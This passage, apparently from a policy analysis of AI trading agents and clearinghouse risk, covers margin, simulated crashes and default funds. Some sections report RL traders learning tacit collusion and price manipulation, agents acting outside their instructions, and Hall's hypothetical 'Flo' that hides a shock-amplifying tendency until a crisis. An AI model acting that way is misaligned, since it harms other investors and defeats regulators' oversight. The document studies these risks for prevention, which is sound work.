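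Robinhood has reported that about 200,000 customers opened these accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion through them, an average of about $8,000 per account. The total is less than 3% of the value of shares traded in 20 minutes of the 2010 flash crash. A few accounts may trade far more than the average, but an agent with a typical balance could not do much damage alone.

### Who is liable for the agent's trades

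Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for every trade the agent places. The company says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, and it accepts no responsibility for losses from their decisions. If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood's support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve the dispute, but this does not guarantee a refund.

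These terms can shift losses to a customer only up to the amount the customer can pay, and they do not change what Robinhood owes a clearinghouse for its customers' trades. Robinhood therefore has its own reason to limit what agents can borrow, even though it disclaims responsibility for their mistakes.

The terms also leave open what securities law requires of a broker whose customers use agents. On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats sent the SEC chairman 13 questions about this, none of them about margin or clearing (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's duties to supervise trading and protect investors, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order sizes, and whether it had studied the risk that similar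 agents would trade in the same direction.

The letter requested answers by 31 July. Two weeks after the deadline, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public response.

British regulators have gone a little further on developers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reported in November that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their products make investment decisions for consumers. These developers would then have their own legal duties, regardless of the broker's contract with the customer.

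### How far one account's loss could travel

Most losses would not exceed the customer's own balance. If an agent spends $10,000 of the customer's cash on shares that then fall 60%, the customer has lost $6,000 and owes nothing. The same applies to crypto bought with cash, and to most options an agent buys, because the buyer of an option can usually lose only what they paid for it.

An agent can also waste money in a calm market. Suppose an automation buys $1,000 of a cryptocurrency one minute and sells it the next, losing 0.5% each time because the buying price is higher than the selling price. If it does this 240 times over eight hours while the customer sleeps, it loses $1,200. The loss doesn't trigger a margin call because the customer hasn't borrowed any money.

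An agent that trades with borrowed money can leave its customer in debt. American rules generally let a customer borrow up to half the price of a share purchase. Suppose a customer deposits $10,000, and the agent borrows another $10,000 from Robinhood and buys $20,000 of one company's shares. The company announces bad news overnight and the shares open 60% lower, leaving the holding worth $8,000. Robinhood sells the shares and keeps the proceeds, but the customer still owes it $2,000.

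| Whose money | When it begins to absorb the loss | Amount in this example |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's balance | With the first dollar lost | $10,000 |
| The customer's other money | When the shares are worth less than the loan | Up to $2,000 |
| Robinhood's capital | If the customer does not pay | Whatever remains of the $2,000 |
| The clearinghouse's default waterfall | If Robinhood's clearing member misses a payment | None |

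NSCC, the clearinghouse for American shares, has no part in the loan. It guarantees the purchase only until the trade settles one business day later. After that, the seller has been paid, and any further fall in the price concerns only the customer and Robinhood. If the price falls before settlement, NSCC collects what it is owed from Robinhood's clearing member, Robinhood Securities. A $2,000 debt could not cause that firm to default, since it appears to have had roughly $700 million on deposit at NSCC even before the margin call of January 2021.

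Some brokers reach the clearinghouse through an independent clearing firm. Robinhood Markets instead owns both the broker that takes the agent's orders and the clearing member that settles them, so both layers of protection depend on one group's finances. If an American broker fails, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces customers' missing securities and cash up to a limit, but it does not cover trading losses or Robinhood's crypto accounts.

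A customer's debt would reach further with futures, because the clearinghouse guarantees the contract for as long as it is open. Suppose an agent at another broker uses $5,000 to hold $60,000 of index futures, and the index drops 10% overnight. The customer loses $6,000, which is $1,000 more than the account held. The broker or its clearing member must pay that $1,000 to the clearinghouse and then try to recover it from the customer. The clearinghouse still receives its money on time, so it doesn't draw on its default waterfall.

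A small account can still harm other investors if the agent trades an obscure stock. An $8,000 order would not visibly move Apple's share price, but it could easily raise the price of a stock with only $20,000 in trades on an ordinary day. The testing agreement makes the user responsible for any market manipulation by the agent, intended or not. This protects Robinhood from the user's complaints but doesn't help anyone who bought at the inflated price.

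### Why few professional firms allow it

An agent working for a large fund could run up a debt big enough to threaten a clearing member, partly because large funds often trade first and post margin later. The available evidence suggests that few such agents exist.

The best figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in October. It covers financial services generally, not trading alone.

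凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes a survey in which 80% of firms used AI agents of some kind, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within the next year. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so 2% probably means about two firms, whose agents may not trade at all. The data are also self-reported, and firms may have judged autonomy by different standards. According to the same report, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

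Other reporting from the autumn also found that firms gave AI little autonomy. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, drew this conclusion from the British survey. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, drew it from a separate survey of capital markets, in which nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production.

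In *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), institutional traders said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in believing this. Their employers' current policies support their view, but those policies could change quickly. Robinhood expanded agents' access from shares alone to include options and crypto in less than six months.

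In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases of agents acting outside their instructions. In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, judged that agents would be more likely to act in ways their developers and users did not intend as they took on harder tasks with less human involvement. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) applies this judgment to both single agents and groups of agents working together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee had also considered the case of many agents responding to similar information.

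The committee called for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by specialists such as Britain's AI Security Institute. These measures apply before an agent causes a loss. Collateral could influence the agent's behaviour before then only if someone who controls the agent cares about losing the collateral.

### Can collateral discipline an agent?

A broker can reject an order that the account cannot afford, whether or not the agent cares about losses. Collateral is also meant to make traders careful with the orders they can afford, but when an agent trades, only the customer has money to lose. A developer could penalise losses during training, or a customer could tell the agent never to risk more than 5% of the account. Either might work well even though the agent has no money at stake.

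One reply is that a firm can manage an AI agent much as it manages a salaried human trader, who also trades against the employer's collateral. The Citigroup trader who overrode the warnings on a $444 billion basket of orders in 2022 was risking the bank's money. Margin has always influenced such traders indirectly, by giving the firm a reason to set limits, supervise its staff and dismiss those who take foolish risks.

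That reply is largely right. An agent's lack of money does not by itself make margin useless, because margin never required the person placing the order to be the one who pays. But a human trader can lose a bonus or a career, or be sentenced to a year of home detention, as Navinder Sarao was. These penalties give traders a reason to be careful even when nobody is watching. With an agent, that care has to come entirely from training and supervision.

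Human traders can have worse incentives than AI agents. A trader whose bonus rises with profits but cannot fall below zero has a reason to gamble, and one who fears dismissal has a reason to hide a loss. An agent has no salary or career to protect, though training could give it similar habits.

A bank can set its trader's pay, limits and instructions together, but control of a retail agent is divided among parties with different interests. The customer owns the collateral but cannot retrain the model. That is up to the developer, who has no money in the account. Robinhood can block the agent's orders, but it bears a loss only after the customer's money has run out. It may also earn money when the agent trades badly, because market makers pay it for customers' orders. The Information noted that agents' orders could be worth more or less to those market makers than ordinary customers' orders.

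Keeping the agent's money in a separate account, and using only what one can afford to lose, as Finder sensibly advises, also gives customers little reason to watch the agent. If a customer deposits $1,000 and there is a 2% chance each year that a fault will lose all of it, the average loss is $20 a year. Checking the agent for ten minutes a week would take almost nine hours a year, and few people would do that to save $20. The separate account is still worth having, because a firm cap on losses is more dependable than a customer's attention. But the cap does not account for harm to other investors, which the customer has almost no financial reason to prevent.

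A large trading firm has far more at stake and can pay people to supervise its agents, but it may still not understand them well. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety, ifeng.com reported. Higher collateral requirements would give these firms a stronger reason to investigate an agent before using it, but they would need the supplier's cooperation to learn much about how it was trained.

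## Experiments with AI traders in simulated markets

AI agents still trade too little money in live accounts to show what would happen if they made up a large part of a market. Researchers have therefore put AI traders into simulated markets, where they can repeat the same crash hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. The results are a serious warning about the harm AI traders could cause through prices, but much weaker evidence about unpaid debts, because the researchers mostly measured prices, orders and profits.

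### Do AI agents trade alike?

Prices respond to the difference between buying and selling, so agents move prices more when they make the same choices. Suppose 400 agents each place a $10,000 order and each is equally likely to buy or sell. If they decide independently, most of the orders offset each other and the typical difference is about $200,000. If they all make the same choice, the difference is $4 million.

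Language models appear to be far from independent. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, cite research in which eight language models' predictions of stock prices tended to move together. In another study they cite, ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula relates such a figure to correlation:

Equivalent number of independent forecasters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

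Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, ρ is about 0.68, and even a thousand forecasters with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 1.5. If the 400 agents' orders were as strongly correlated, their typical imbalance would be about $3.3 million.

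That last figure is only illustrative, because agents with the same forecast may place different orders. One might already own the stock, and another might have instructions from its customer to avoid risk. Human traders also read the same news and copy one another, so a comparison with fully independent forecasters does not show that replacing people with AI would make markets more correlated.

In a simulated market run by Ross and colleagues, language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary made the same pricing mistakes, and more capable models acted more alike, as Wang and Saxena report. Better models may therefore not solve the problem. If they converge on the most sensible reading of the news, they will usually be right, but they will all make the same mistake when the news is false.

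A stress test by Apte found that shared prompts also concentrated agents' actions. Agents may therefore act somewhat less alike if customers write their own instructions, even if they all use the same model.

### How 400 agents deepened a simulated crash

Wang and Saxena also tested how similar decisions could affect prices. They gave three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a position in one stock and measured how each one traded it. They then used these decisions to drive hundreds of agents in a simulated market, based on a kind of model economists have long used to study crashes, in which some traders buy when a price looks low and others follow trends.

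All three models sold the whole position after one false headline. They did the same when given the false press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

| Simulated situation | Result |
|---|---|
| False headline, 400 agents | The market crashed in every run |
| False headline, with the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks | The pause did not start in any of 300 runs |
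| A crash the size of the one in 2010 | The price fell 9.2% |
| The same crash with 400 agents that sell when prices fall | The price fell 17.3% |
| Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the language model | Both effects disappeared |

The headline did so much damage because every agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The deeper version of the 2010 crash happened without false news. Selling as a price falls can be sensible risk management for one agent, but here 400 agents did it at once, which caused the harm. This result depends on the tendency of the model Wang and Saxena used to sell when prices fall.

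The halts and loss limits worked in 15 variations of the simulation, which makes that finding more dependable than the figure of 400 agents. The number of agents it takes to cause a crash depends on how much each one holds compared with normal trading. For example, if 400 agents each held $8,000 of a stock, they could sell $3.2 million of it, or 16% of a day's trading in a stock with $20 million of daily volume.

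Under the American rule, a pause normally starts only after a stock has stayed at the edge of its permitted price range for 15 seconds. A sudden fall can end before then, which may be why the pause never started.

Margin would probably not have stopped these agents either. An agent that sells shares its customer already owns doesn't create a debt for the customer. Selling futures it bought earlier lowers its initial margin requirement.

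The main results cover pauses, halts and loss limits, but not margin calls, forced sales or defaults, which could have made the crash considerably worse. The agents sold only what they owned, but their selling could still have pushed other traders into debt. Suppose a trader outside the group holds $1 million of futures and has deposited $100,000 of margin. The trader would have $8,000 left after a 9.2% fall, but would owe $73,000 after a 17.3% fall.

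### Safeguards missing from published designs

Most published trading agents lack the limits that worked in the simulation. Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic designs on whether an agent could foresee a crash, react to it quickly, contain its losses and recover afterwards. Twelve received no credit on at least one of these four measures. None of the papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond.

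Seven of the designs had published code, and none of it enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. In four cases the code lacked a component that the paper or documentation described. QuantAgent, for example, was missing its risk agent.

If a customer tells an agent never to risk more than 5% of the account, the model may misread that instruction or give it too little weight when alarming news arrives. But a few lines of ordinary code outside the model can enforce the same limit by rejecting any order that exceeds it, regardless of how the model arrived at it. A broker's collateral check before each order works the same way.

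The code audit may overstate the danger in practice. None of the seven releases could send an order to a market, so anyone who wanted to trade with them would have to build that part and could add limits at the same time. Many brokers also impose their own limits. But developers copy a few well-known designs, and the most widely used one has over 100,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Limits missing from that design could easily be missing from products too.

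The ratings also involve a lot of judgement. Ratings based on the papers matched ratings based on the code in only 39 of 63 cases, and a language model's assessments of the same designs differed from the human experts' on 53% of judgements. The missing stop-losses are firmer evidence, because it is easier to check whether code contains a limit than to rate how well a design would recover from a crash.

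### Collusion between reinforcement-learning traders

Agents that herd usually gain nothing from trading alike. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied whether AI traders would also learn to cooperate at others' expense. Their traders used reinforcement learning to find profitable order sizes by trial and error, and they knew more than the rest of the market about what an asset was worth.

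Hall (2024) summarises an early version of the results in *Monsters in the deep*, a speech about AI and financial stability. In some simulated markets, the traders earned almost as much as a full cartel would, although nobody had programmed them to collude. Their behaviour also made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

Traders can make more money by buying less. For example, suppose two traders know that a share priced at $10 is worth $12, and that every 1,000 shares they buy in total raises the price they both pay by $1.

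| What they do | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back, like a cartel | 500 each | $11.00 | $500 each |
| Both compete | 667 each | $11.33 | $444 each |
| One holds back and the other cheats | 500 and 750 | $11.25 | $375 and $563 |

A trader that cheats earns an extra $63 once. If the other trader notices the higher price and competes from then on, the cheater earns $56 less in each later round than it would have by cooperating, so after two such rounds it is worse off. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy because each trader holds back only while the price suggests that the other is too. The traders don't have to exchange messages or agree on anything.

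The AI traders learned such strategies when others did little random trading. With a lot of random trading, a price of $11.25 might only mean that someone else happened to buy, so the threat of retaliation is no longer effective. In those markets the AI traders still made unusually high profits, but by learning to trade too cautiously.

Trial and error can make AI traders too cautious because bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck. A trader that loses money on a large order through bad luck may stop placing large orders and never learn that they are profitable on average, whereas one that does well through good luck repeats the order and soon learns its true value. When every trader makes the mistake of stopping too soon, they all hold back as a cartel would, but without threats or punishments for a regulator to find.

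In a paper for a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein (2026) reports that reinforcement-learning traders in simulations also manipulate prices for profit. This can make prices more volatile and fragile.

The traders in the collusion study faced no margin calls, forced sales or defaults, and margin would have done little to restrain them. Collusion is profitable, so the traders could meet margin calls. In the example, each also holds 25% fewer shares than it would under competition, so it would need less margin. Collusion could still hurt the clearinghouse indirectly, because it makes the market less liquid, and a defaulter's positions are then more expensive to close.

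It is hard to know how often this would happen in real markets. Reinforcement-learning traders usually need very many rounds to settle on a strategy, and real markets contain many traders who come and go. Language-model agents like those on Robinhood do not normally learn by trading against one another, although a capable model might work out the advantage of holding back by reasoning.

### Jonathan Hall's speeches in 2024 and 2026

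Jonathan Hall, a former trader, is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. In a 2024 speech, he described a thought experiment about two AI traders, Val and Flo, that covered the dangers of both herding and collusion.

Val buys assets priced below their fundamental value and sells those priced above it. If Val outperforms people, investors will move money to it and to similar models. Prices then become more accurate in calm times, but the market is less able to absorb a surprise because fewer traders hold a different view. As more money follows one strategy, traders also have to borrow more to keep their returns up.

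Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that almost collapsed in 1998 before the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue. The fund's value-at-risk calculations had left out periods as volatile as 1987, and margin models based on calm periods have the same weakness.

Flo makes money by predicting what other traders will do. It might learn that it profits most when markets are unstable, and so act to make a shock bigger. This would be clear misalignment, and hard to detect because Flo might behave normally until a shock occurred.

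Hall therefore proposed stress tests that look for hidden tendencies as well as losses. He also wanted developers to test each agent in simulated markets with many others, set tightly monitored limits on its losses, and train it to follow the regulators' rule book. Tests would have to check whether an agent values compliance itself or only avoids getting caught. He understood that some firms were already using a more cautious option, in which AI looks for trading signals and simpler, more predictable algorithms place the orders.

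Hall stressed that he was describing possible future traders. He also accepted that AI could make markets more diverse, at least at first. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech called "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). He warned that autonomous AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of traders willing to buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

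Collusion and amplification were already his main concerns in 2024. The threat to liquidity is more prominent in Jakubowski's summary than in the earlier speech, where it came up mainly as a result of the collusion experiment. By the second speech, AI agents were trading customers' money, so the circumstances had changed more than the argument.

### Project Logos

By then the Bank of England was also testing some of these ideas. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told Parliament in a letter that the Bank would look for herding that could amplify selloffs (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

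In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched a project with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to study language models as portfolio managers. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which these models and rule-based managers divide money between investments. The researchers plan to compare how each kind of manager interprets information, allocates capital and responds to constraints over time, and to look for the conditions that make decisions more or less correlated. They also plan to study amplification under stress and test interventions that might change the agents' behaviour.

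How destabilising a language model looks will depend heavily on the rules chosen for the comparison group. Suppose a rule-based fund keeps 60% of its money in shares and starts with $60 million of shares and $40 million of bonds. If shares fall 20%, it has $48 million of shares in a portfolio worth $88 million and must buy $4.8 million more to return to 60%. A language model that sold after the same fall would look destabilising next to this fund, but it could look steady next to a fund whose rule is to sell all its shares after a 15% fall.

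BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report. It lists the project as ongoing, and Business Quarter described it as still under way in late November. The partners do not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. In its description of the project, BIS mentions constraints on the managers but not margin calls, forced sales or default.

Researchers at the ECB have used a narrower setting, in which autonomous AI agents own shares in a mutual fund and decide whether to redeem them. An investor might leave because the fund's assets look weak or because other investors seem about to leave. The second reason can cause a run on an otherwise sound fund. Such a run resembles the danger Knight Capital faced in 2012 when its lenders began cutting credit, but an investor who redeems a fund share faces no margin call.

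### What simulations without a clearinghouse can and cannot show

A simulation is best at showing cause and effect. Researchers still disagree about how much the fund company's sales, high-frequency traders and Navinder Sarao each contributed to the flash crash of 2010, because nobody can rerun that afternoon without one of them. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, adding the agents increased the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%.

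Simulations can also reveal harm that tests of a single agent would miss. The Financial Policy Committee recognised in its November assessment that AI agents could put pressure on markets even when each one pursues its intended objective, Business Quarter reported. For example, a developer who tested one agent that sells as prices fall would probably find nothing wrong with it.

The size of a simulated crash is much less reliable. Real markets have investors who buy when a price looks far too low, staff who disconnect faulty systems, and exchanges that cancel some trades. A simulation that leaves these out may exaggerate the fall. A simulation of one stock may understate the damage, because it cannot show a fall spreading from futures to shares, as happened in 2010.

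Leaving out margin could bias the result in either direction. Suppose ten funds with $10 million each use AI agents that would each hold $500 million of index futures if there were no margin requirement. A margin requirement of 3.3% of the position limits each fund to about $300 million. Together, the funds could then sell at most about $3 billion in a panic instead of $5 billion, so a simulation without margin would overstate the danger.

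If volatility then doubles, margin rises to 6.6% and each fund's $10 million supports only about $150 million of futures. Even before counting losses, the ten funds would have to sell a total of $1.5 billion of futures regardless of their agents' strategies, and a simulation without margin would omit these sales.

A simulation without a clearinghouse also can't show what happens after a trader defaults. The members invited to bid for the defaulter's positions may be using agents that are selling the same contracts. An experiment would need to include the auction to show whether correlated agents increased the loss on those positions, and the default fund to show who covered it.

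A more useful experiment would run the same agents through the same news three times: without margin, with margin paid twice a day on a timetable like CME's, and with the broker checking their collateral before every order. Researchers would separately record the losses of the agents' own clients, the losses of others who traded at distorted prices, and any unpaid debts. This would show whether a rule reduced the total damage or only moved it between groups.

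Such an experiment could also test whether agents rewarded for their return on collateral shift towards positions whose risk the margin model understates. Researchers could reward one group this way and another for profit alone, then compare how much each group lost beyond its margin in a crash absent from the training data. BIS intends Logos to be a reusable base for later research, so central banks might be able to add a clearinghouse to it instead of building a new simulated market.

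## Whether the default fund could cover many agents failing at once

Under the Cover 2 standard, a clearinghouse prepares for two defaults. But if several members or their clients use AI agents built on the same model or bought from the same supplier, one fault could harm them all on the same day.

Multiple defaults with a common cause have happened before. In 1983 six brokers defaulted at the Kuala Lumpur Commodity Clearing House, which cleared palm oil contracts, after one trader built up uncovered positions and the managers failed to act. *Why Is a CCP failure very unlikely?* (McLaughlin and Berndsen, 2021) lists this among four cases since 1974 in which a clearinghouse used up its prefunded money. The Malaysian clearinghouse and a French one went into liquidation. The other two, in Hong Kong and New Zealand, raised extra money or tore up contracts.

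### How a shared fault changes the odds

Suppose a clearinghouse has twenty members, each with a 1% chance of defaulting in a given year. If the defaults are independent, the chance that three or more members default in the same year is about 0.1%.

Now suppose five of the members trade with the same AI model, and a single fault in that model accounts for half of each member's 1% annual default risk. The fault has a 0.5% chance of occurring each year, and all five default if it does. I invented these numbers to illustrate how much a common cause can raise the risk of simultaneous defaults.

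| Chance in one year | Independent defaults | Five members share a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A particular member defaults | 1% | 1% |
| At least one member defaults | 18% | 17% |
| Three or more default | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Five or more default | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

The chance of at least one default has fallen slightly, and no member has become riskier, so a supervisor who assessed each member separately would miss the change.

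The effect is proportionally greater when members are safer. If each member's default risk is 0.2% instead of 1%, the chance of three or more independent defaults is about 0.0009%. If a shared fault accounts for half of the default risk at five members, that chance rises to about 0.1%, more than 100 times as high.

The example assumes that the fault is severe enough to bankrupt all five members, which is a strong assumption because a large bank can absorb a loss that would destroy a small broker. Whether the fund is sufficient also depends on the total loss rather than the number of defaults, and five small members may cost it less than the two largest. But if the defaulting members' agents traded alike, as the simulations suggest they might, the clearinghouse would probably have similar positions to sell at the same time.

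A shared supplier could also go offline. The agents would then stop trading, which is usually less dangerous than trading wrongly, but their owners might be unable to hedge existing positions while prices moved.

### What cash calls on the survivors could add

McLaughlin and Berndsen, who both work at the London clearinghouse LCH, argue that the default fund is only part of the protection. They mainly analyze a Cover 1 clearinghouse that can call on each surviving member for up to twice its original contribution. The largest member's default uses up the fund. The first call pays for a second default of similar size, and a second call rebuilds the fund. They accept that a third such default would probably leave nothing.

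They do not work out the Cover 2 case, but the arithmetic is simple if the members are all the same size. Suppose each of twenty members would leave a loss of $100 million above its initial margin if it defaulted. A Cover 1 fund then holds $100 million and a Cover 2 fund holds $200 million. This example leaves out the clearinghouse's own capital because it is usually small.

| Defaults | Loss above initial margin | Unpaid after a Cover 1 fund and two calls | Unpaid after a Cover 2 fund and two calls |
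|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $200 million | None | None |
| Three | $300 million | $30 million | None |
| Five | $500 million | $250 million | None, but all the money is gone |

A Cover 2 clearinghouse can therefore only just cover five equal defaults in this example. But $300 million of the $500 million comes from calling on each of the fifteen surviving members for $20 million. If one survivor doesn't pay, the clearinghouse is $20 million short. If its rules limit calls to 100% of contributions, it is $150 million short even when every survivor pays.

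McLaughlin and Berndsen show that a Cover 1 clearinghouse can still handle two defaults when some surviving members refuse its calls for money, as long as the defaulters and the members that refuse together contributed no more than half the default fund. With twenty equal members, eight of the eighteen survivors could refuse. McLaughlin and Berndsen expect few refusals, because members should have set money aside for the calls. This is reasonable when the survivors are healthy, but a shared fault might weaken some of them too.

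Another part of their argument depends more heavily on members' defaults being independent of large price moves. A member with a B credit rating has about a 5% chance of defaulting in a year. For margin that covers 99.5% of price moves, they multiply 5% by the remaining 0.5% and get 0.025%, which is comparable to the risk of lending to a borrower with one of the highest credit ratings.

That multiplication works only if the member's default is unrelated to the size of its trading loss. When an agent's trades bankrupt its owner, the loss causes the default and is therefore much more likely to exceed the margin. If margin were too small in 20% of such defaults, the risk would be 1%, or 40 times their figure. HanMag Securities and Einar Aas both defaulted because of positions that then cost other members money.

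The paper's title also uses "failure" in a narrow sense. A clearinghouse can reduce payments to members with gains or tear up contracts, so its rules can eventually allocate any default loss to somebody. The clearinghouse may well survive five defaults, but the remaining members could pay heavily.

### How failures spread from clients to members

*Central Counterparty Default Waterfalls and Systemic Loss* (Ghamami, Paddrik and Zhang, 2022) uses confidential US data to examine how much everyone in the credit default swap market loses, whether or not the clearinghouse survives. An earlier version with the same title (Paddrik and Zhang, 2020) describes the model and its results in detail.

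The data cover cleared and uncleared positions on 3 October 2014. The network consists of one clearinghouse, ICE Clear Credit, its 30 members, 364 clients and 534 firms that traded only outside it. ICE Clear Credit held $14.1 billion of initial margin, a default fund of $2.4 billion and $50 million of its own capital for defaults.

Paddrik and Zhang apply a severe scenario from the Federal Reserve's 2015 bank stress test, in which the cost of insuring against borrowers' defaults jumps. They calculate what each firm then owes, assuming at first that everyone pays. Next, firms without enough money pay each creditor the same fraction of what it is owed. This leaves some creditors short too, so Paddrik and Zhang repeat the calculation until no new shortfalls appear.

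Because members are liable for their clients' debts, a member with several failing clients may default even if its own trades are sound. In March 2020, a client's default cost the clearing member ABN Amro an estimated $200 million, according to Paddrik and Zhang.

At the Federal Reserve's original shock, losses total $12.4 billion. Clients bear 18% of these losses, firms outside the clearinghouse bear 9%, and members bear almost all the rest. At smaller shocks, most of the members' losses come from covering their clients. The clearinghouse's prefunded money runs out when the shock is about 1.2 times the original.

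At the original shock, changing the waterfall makes little difference to total losses, which differ by 11% between a clearinghouse with no default fund and one with an unlimited fund. At twice that shock, the difference exceeds 50%, because the clearinghouse's own missed payments begin to cause further defaults.

Paddrik and Zhang also hold the total prefunded money constant and vary how much of it members share. Shared money is more useful in a crisis because, unlike initial margin, it can cover any member's debt. If about 2% is shared, as is typical of South American clearinghouses, the money lasts until the shock reaches 1.2 times the original. It lasts beyond 1.75 times with the average share in Asia (31%) or Europe (26%).

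This supports larger default funds as protection against many simultaneous failures, but they have two drawbacks. Careful members pay more for the mistakes of careless ones, as they did after HanMag's default. Expensive contributions may also drive trades away from the clearinghouse. In the model, clearing more trades reduces losses more than strengthening the fund does, until the shock is about 1.25 times its original size. In the example with twenty members, a fund that covered five defaults without any calls would raise each member's contribution from $10 million to $25 million.

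The model probably overestimates how often firms default. Paddrik and Zhang estimate each firm's available cash from the largest payments it had made in the past, although a big bank could usually find much more. They also add up every missed payment, so the same missing dollar can be counted several times as the shortfall passes from firm to firm. The data do not show which member clears for which client, so Paddrik and Zhang had to guess this from the firms' other trades.

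However, two simplifications make the model understate losses. It leaves out the cost of selling defaulters' positions, and it assumes that firms default only because of the price shock, although a faulty agent could bankrupt a client in a calm market.

The dollar figures are therefore less reliable than the description of how losses spread. If a shared fault hit AI agents at many funds, the clearing members would pay first, and their capital would matter more than the default fund until some of them ran out of money.

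### What supervisors have tested

The latest British test, which the Bank of England published in December 2025, covered LCH, ICE Clear Europe and LME Clear. The main scenario combines many price moves over two days, including falls of 13% in American shares and 17% in Brent crude oil. The Bank considers these moves a 1 in 3,500 event. The test then assumes that, at each clearing service, the two members whose default would do the most damage fail.

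The worst-hit service, at ICE Clear Europe, used 19% of its default fund. When the Bank added the cost of selling large positions in thin markets, this rose to 39%, and LME Clear used 53% of its fund, the largest share of any fund. In the main scenario, ICE Clear Europe's fund would run out only if there were at least three defaults and these extra selling costs were included.

The Bank also tested larger groups of defaulters, and none caused a bigger loss than the two worst members. One group was all 18 of LME Clear's non-bank financial members, and none of them lost more than its own margin and default fund contribution. In the 2024 test, when metal prices moved the opposite way, nine of the 18 lost more than that. The number of defaults evidently matters less than whether the defaulters all hold losing positions, which might happen if they shared an AI model.

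In the United States, the CFTC's *Supervisory Stress Test of Derivatives Clearing Organizations* (2024) covered 11 clearing services at nine clearinghouses. CFTC staff took the price moves from 11 volatile days from 2020 to 2023 and multiplied them until the money ran out. The table gives the smallest multiple that used up the money at any service.

| | Futures and options | Swaps and currency contracts |
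|---|---|---|
| Two defaults use up the prefunded money | 1.9 times | 3.7 times |
| Three defaults use up everything, including cash calls | 3.6 times | 4.1 times |

Under the actual historical price moves, no service would have used more than 0.4% of the surviving members' default fund contributions, no matter how many members defaulted. Swaps look stronger partly because the staff multiplied one-day price moves, while margin on swaps has to cover at least five days of price moves.

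The European Union's last completed stress test, in July 2024, confirmed that its clearing system was resilient overall, according to Agence Europe's *European Securities and Markets Authority publishes its fifth report on resilience*. A sixth test of 16 clearinghouses began in 2026, and results are due in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA launches sixth stress test exercise for CCPs*. In that test, ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, will assess for the first time how clearinghouses' emergency measures would affect everyone else.

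Neither the British nor the American test included a common software or AI fault. The ESRB (2026), an EU body, describes the new European scenario it designed as a set of sudden shifts in asset prices.

All these scenarios start with a change in prices. The British and American tests also used members' positions on a fixed date (26 March 2025 for the Bank and 1 September 2023 for the CFTC). By then, clearinghouses had calculated margin on those positions. A runaway agent can build a new position before anyone collects margin on it, as Knight Capital's program did. The tests are good evidence that default funds could withstand a market crash, but little evidence about whether they could withstand a fault shared by many agents.

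The Bank could adapt its existing method to run a more relevant test. It already chooses groups of defaulters by type, so it could choose the members that rely on a particular AI supplier. It could then add the positions their agents might build before a limit stopped them. The hardest part would be finding out which members and clients use which models.

### The same banks at many clearinghouses

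The clearinghouses in these tests depend on many of the same banks. Of the 124 members in the CFTC's test, half used only one of the 11 services, but 12 used at least eight, including one that used all 11.

Suppose a bank belongs to eight clearinghouses like the Cover 2 one in the example, and the same five members default at all of them. The bank loses the $10 million it paid into each fund, or $80 million in total. It must also find $160 million in new cash for the calls, though each clearinghouse may have judged its own $20 million call affordable.

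Large banks could probably bear such losses. In its most extreme comparison, the CFTC multiplied the price moves of 18 March 2020 by 8.4 and assumed three defaults. The 20 surviving members that paid the most would lose an average of $2.3 billion each. The bank worst affected relative to its capital would lose 6.2% of its Tier 1 capital, its main cushion against losses. When the CFTC multiplied the moves by three, no bank in that group would lose more than 0.29%.

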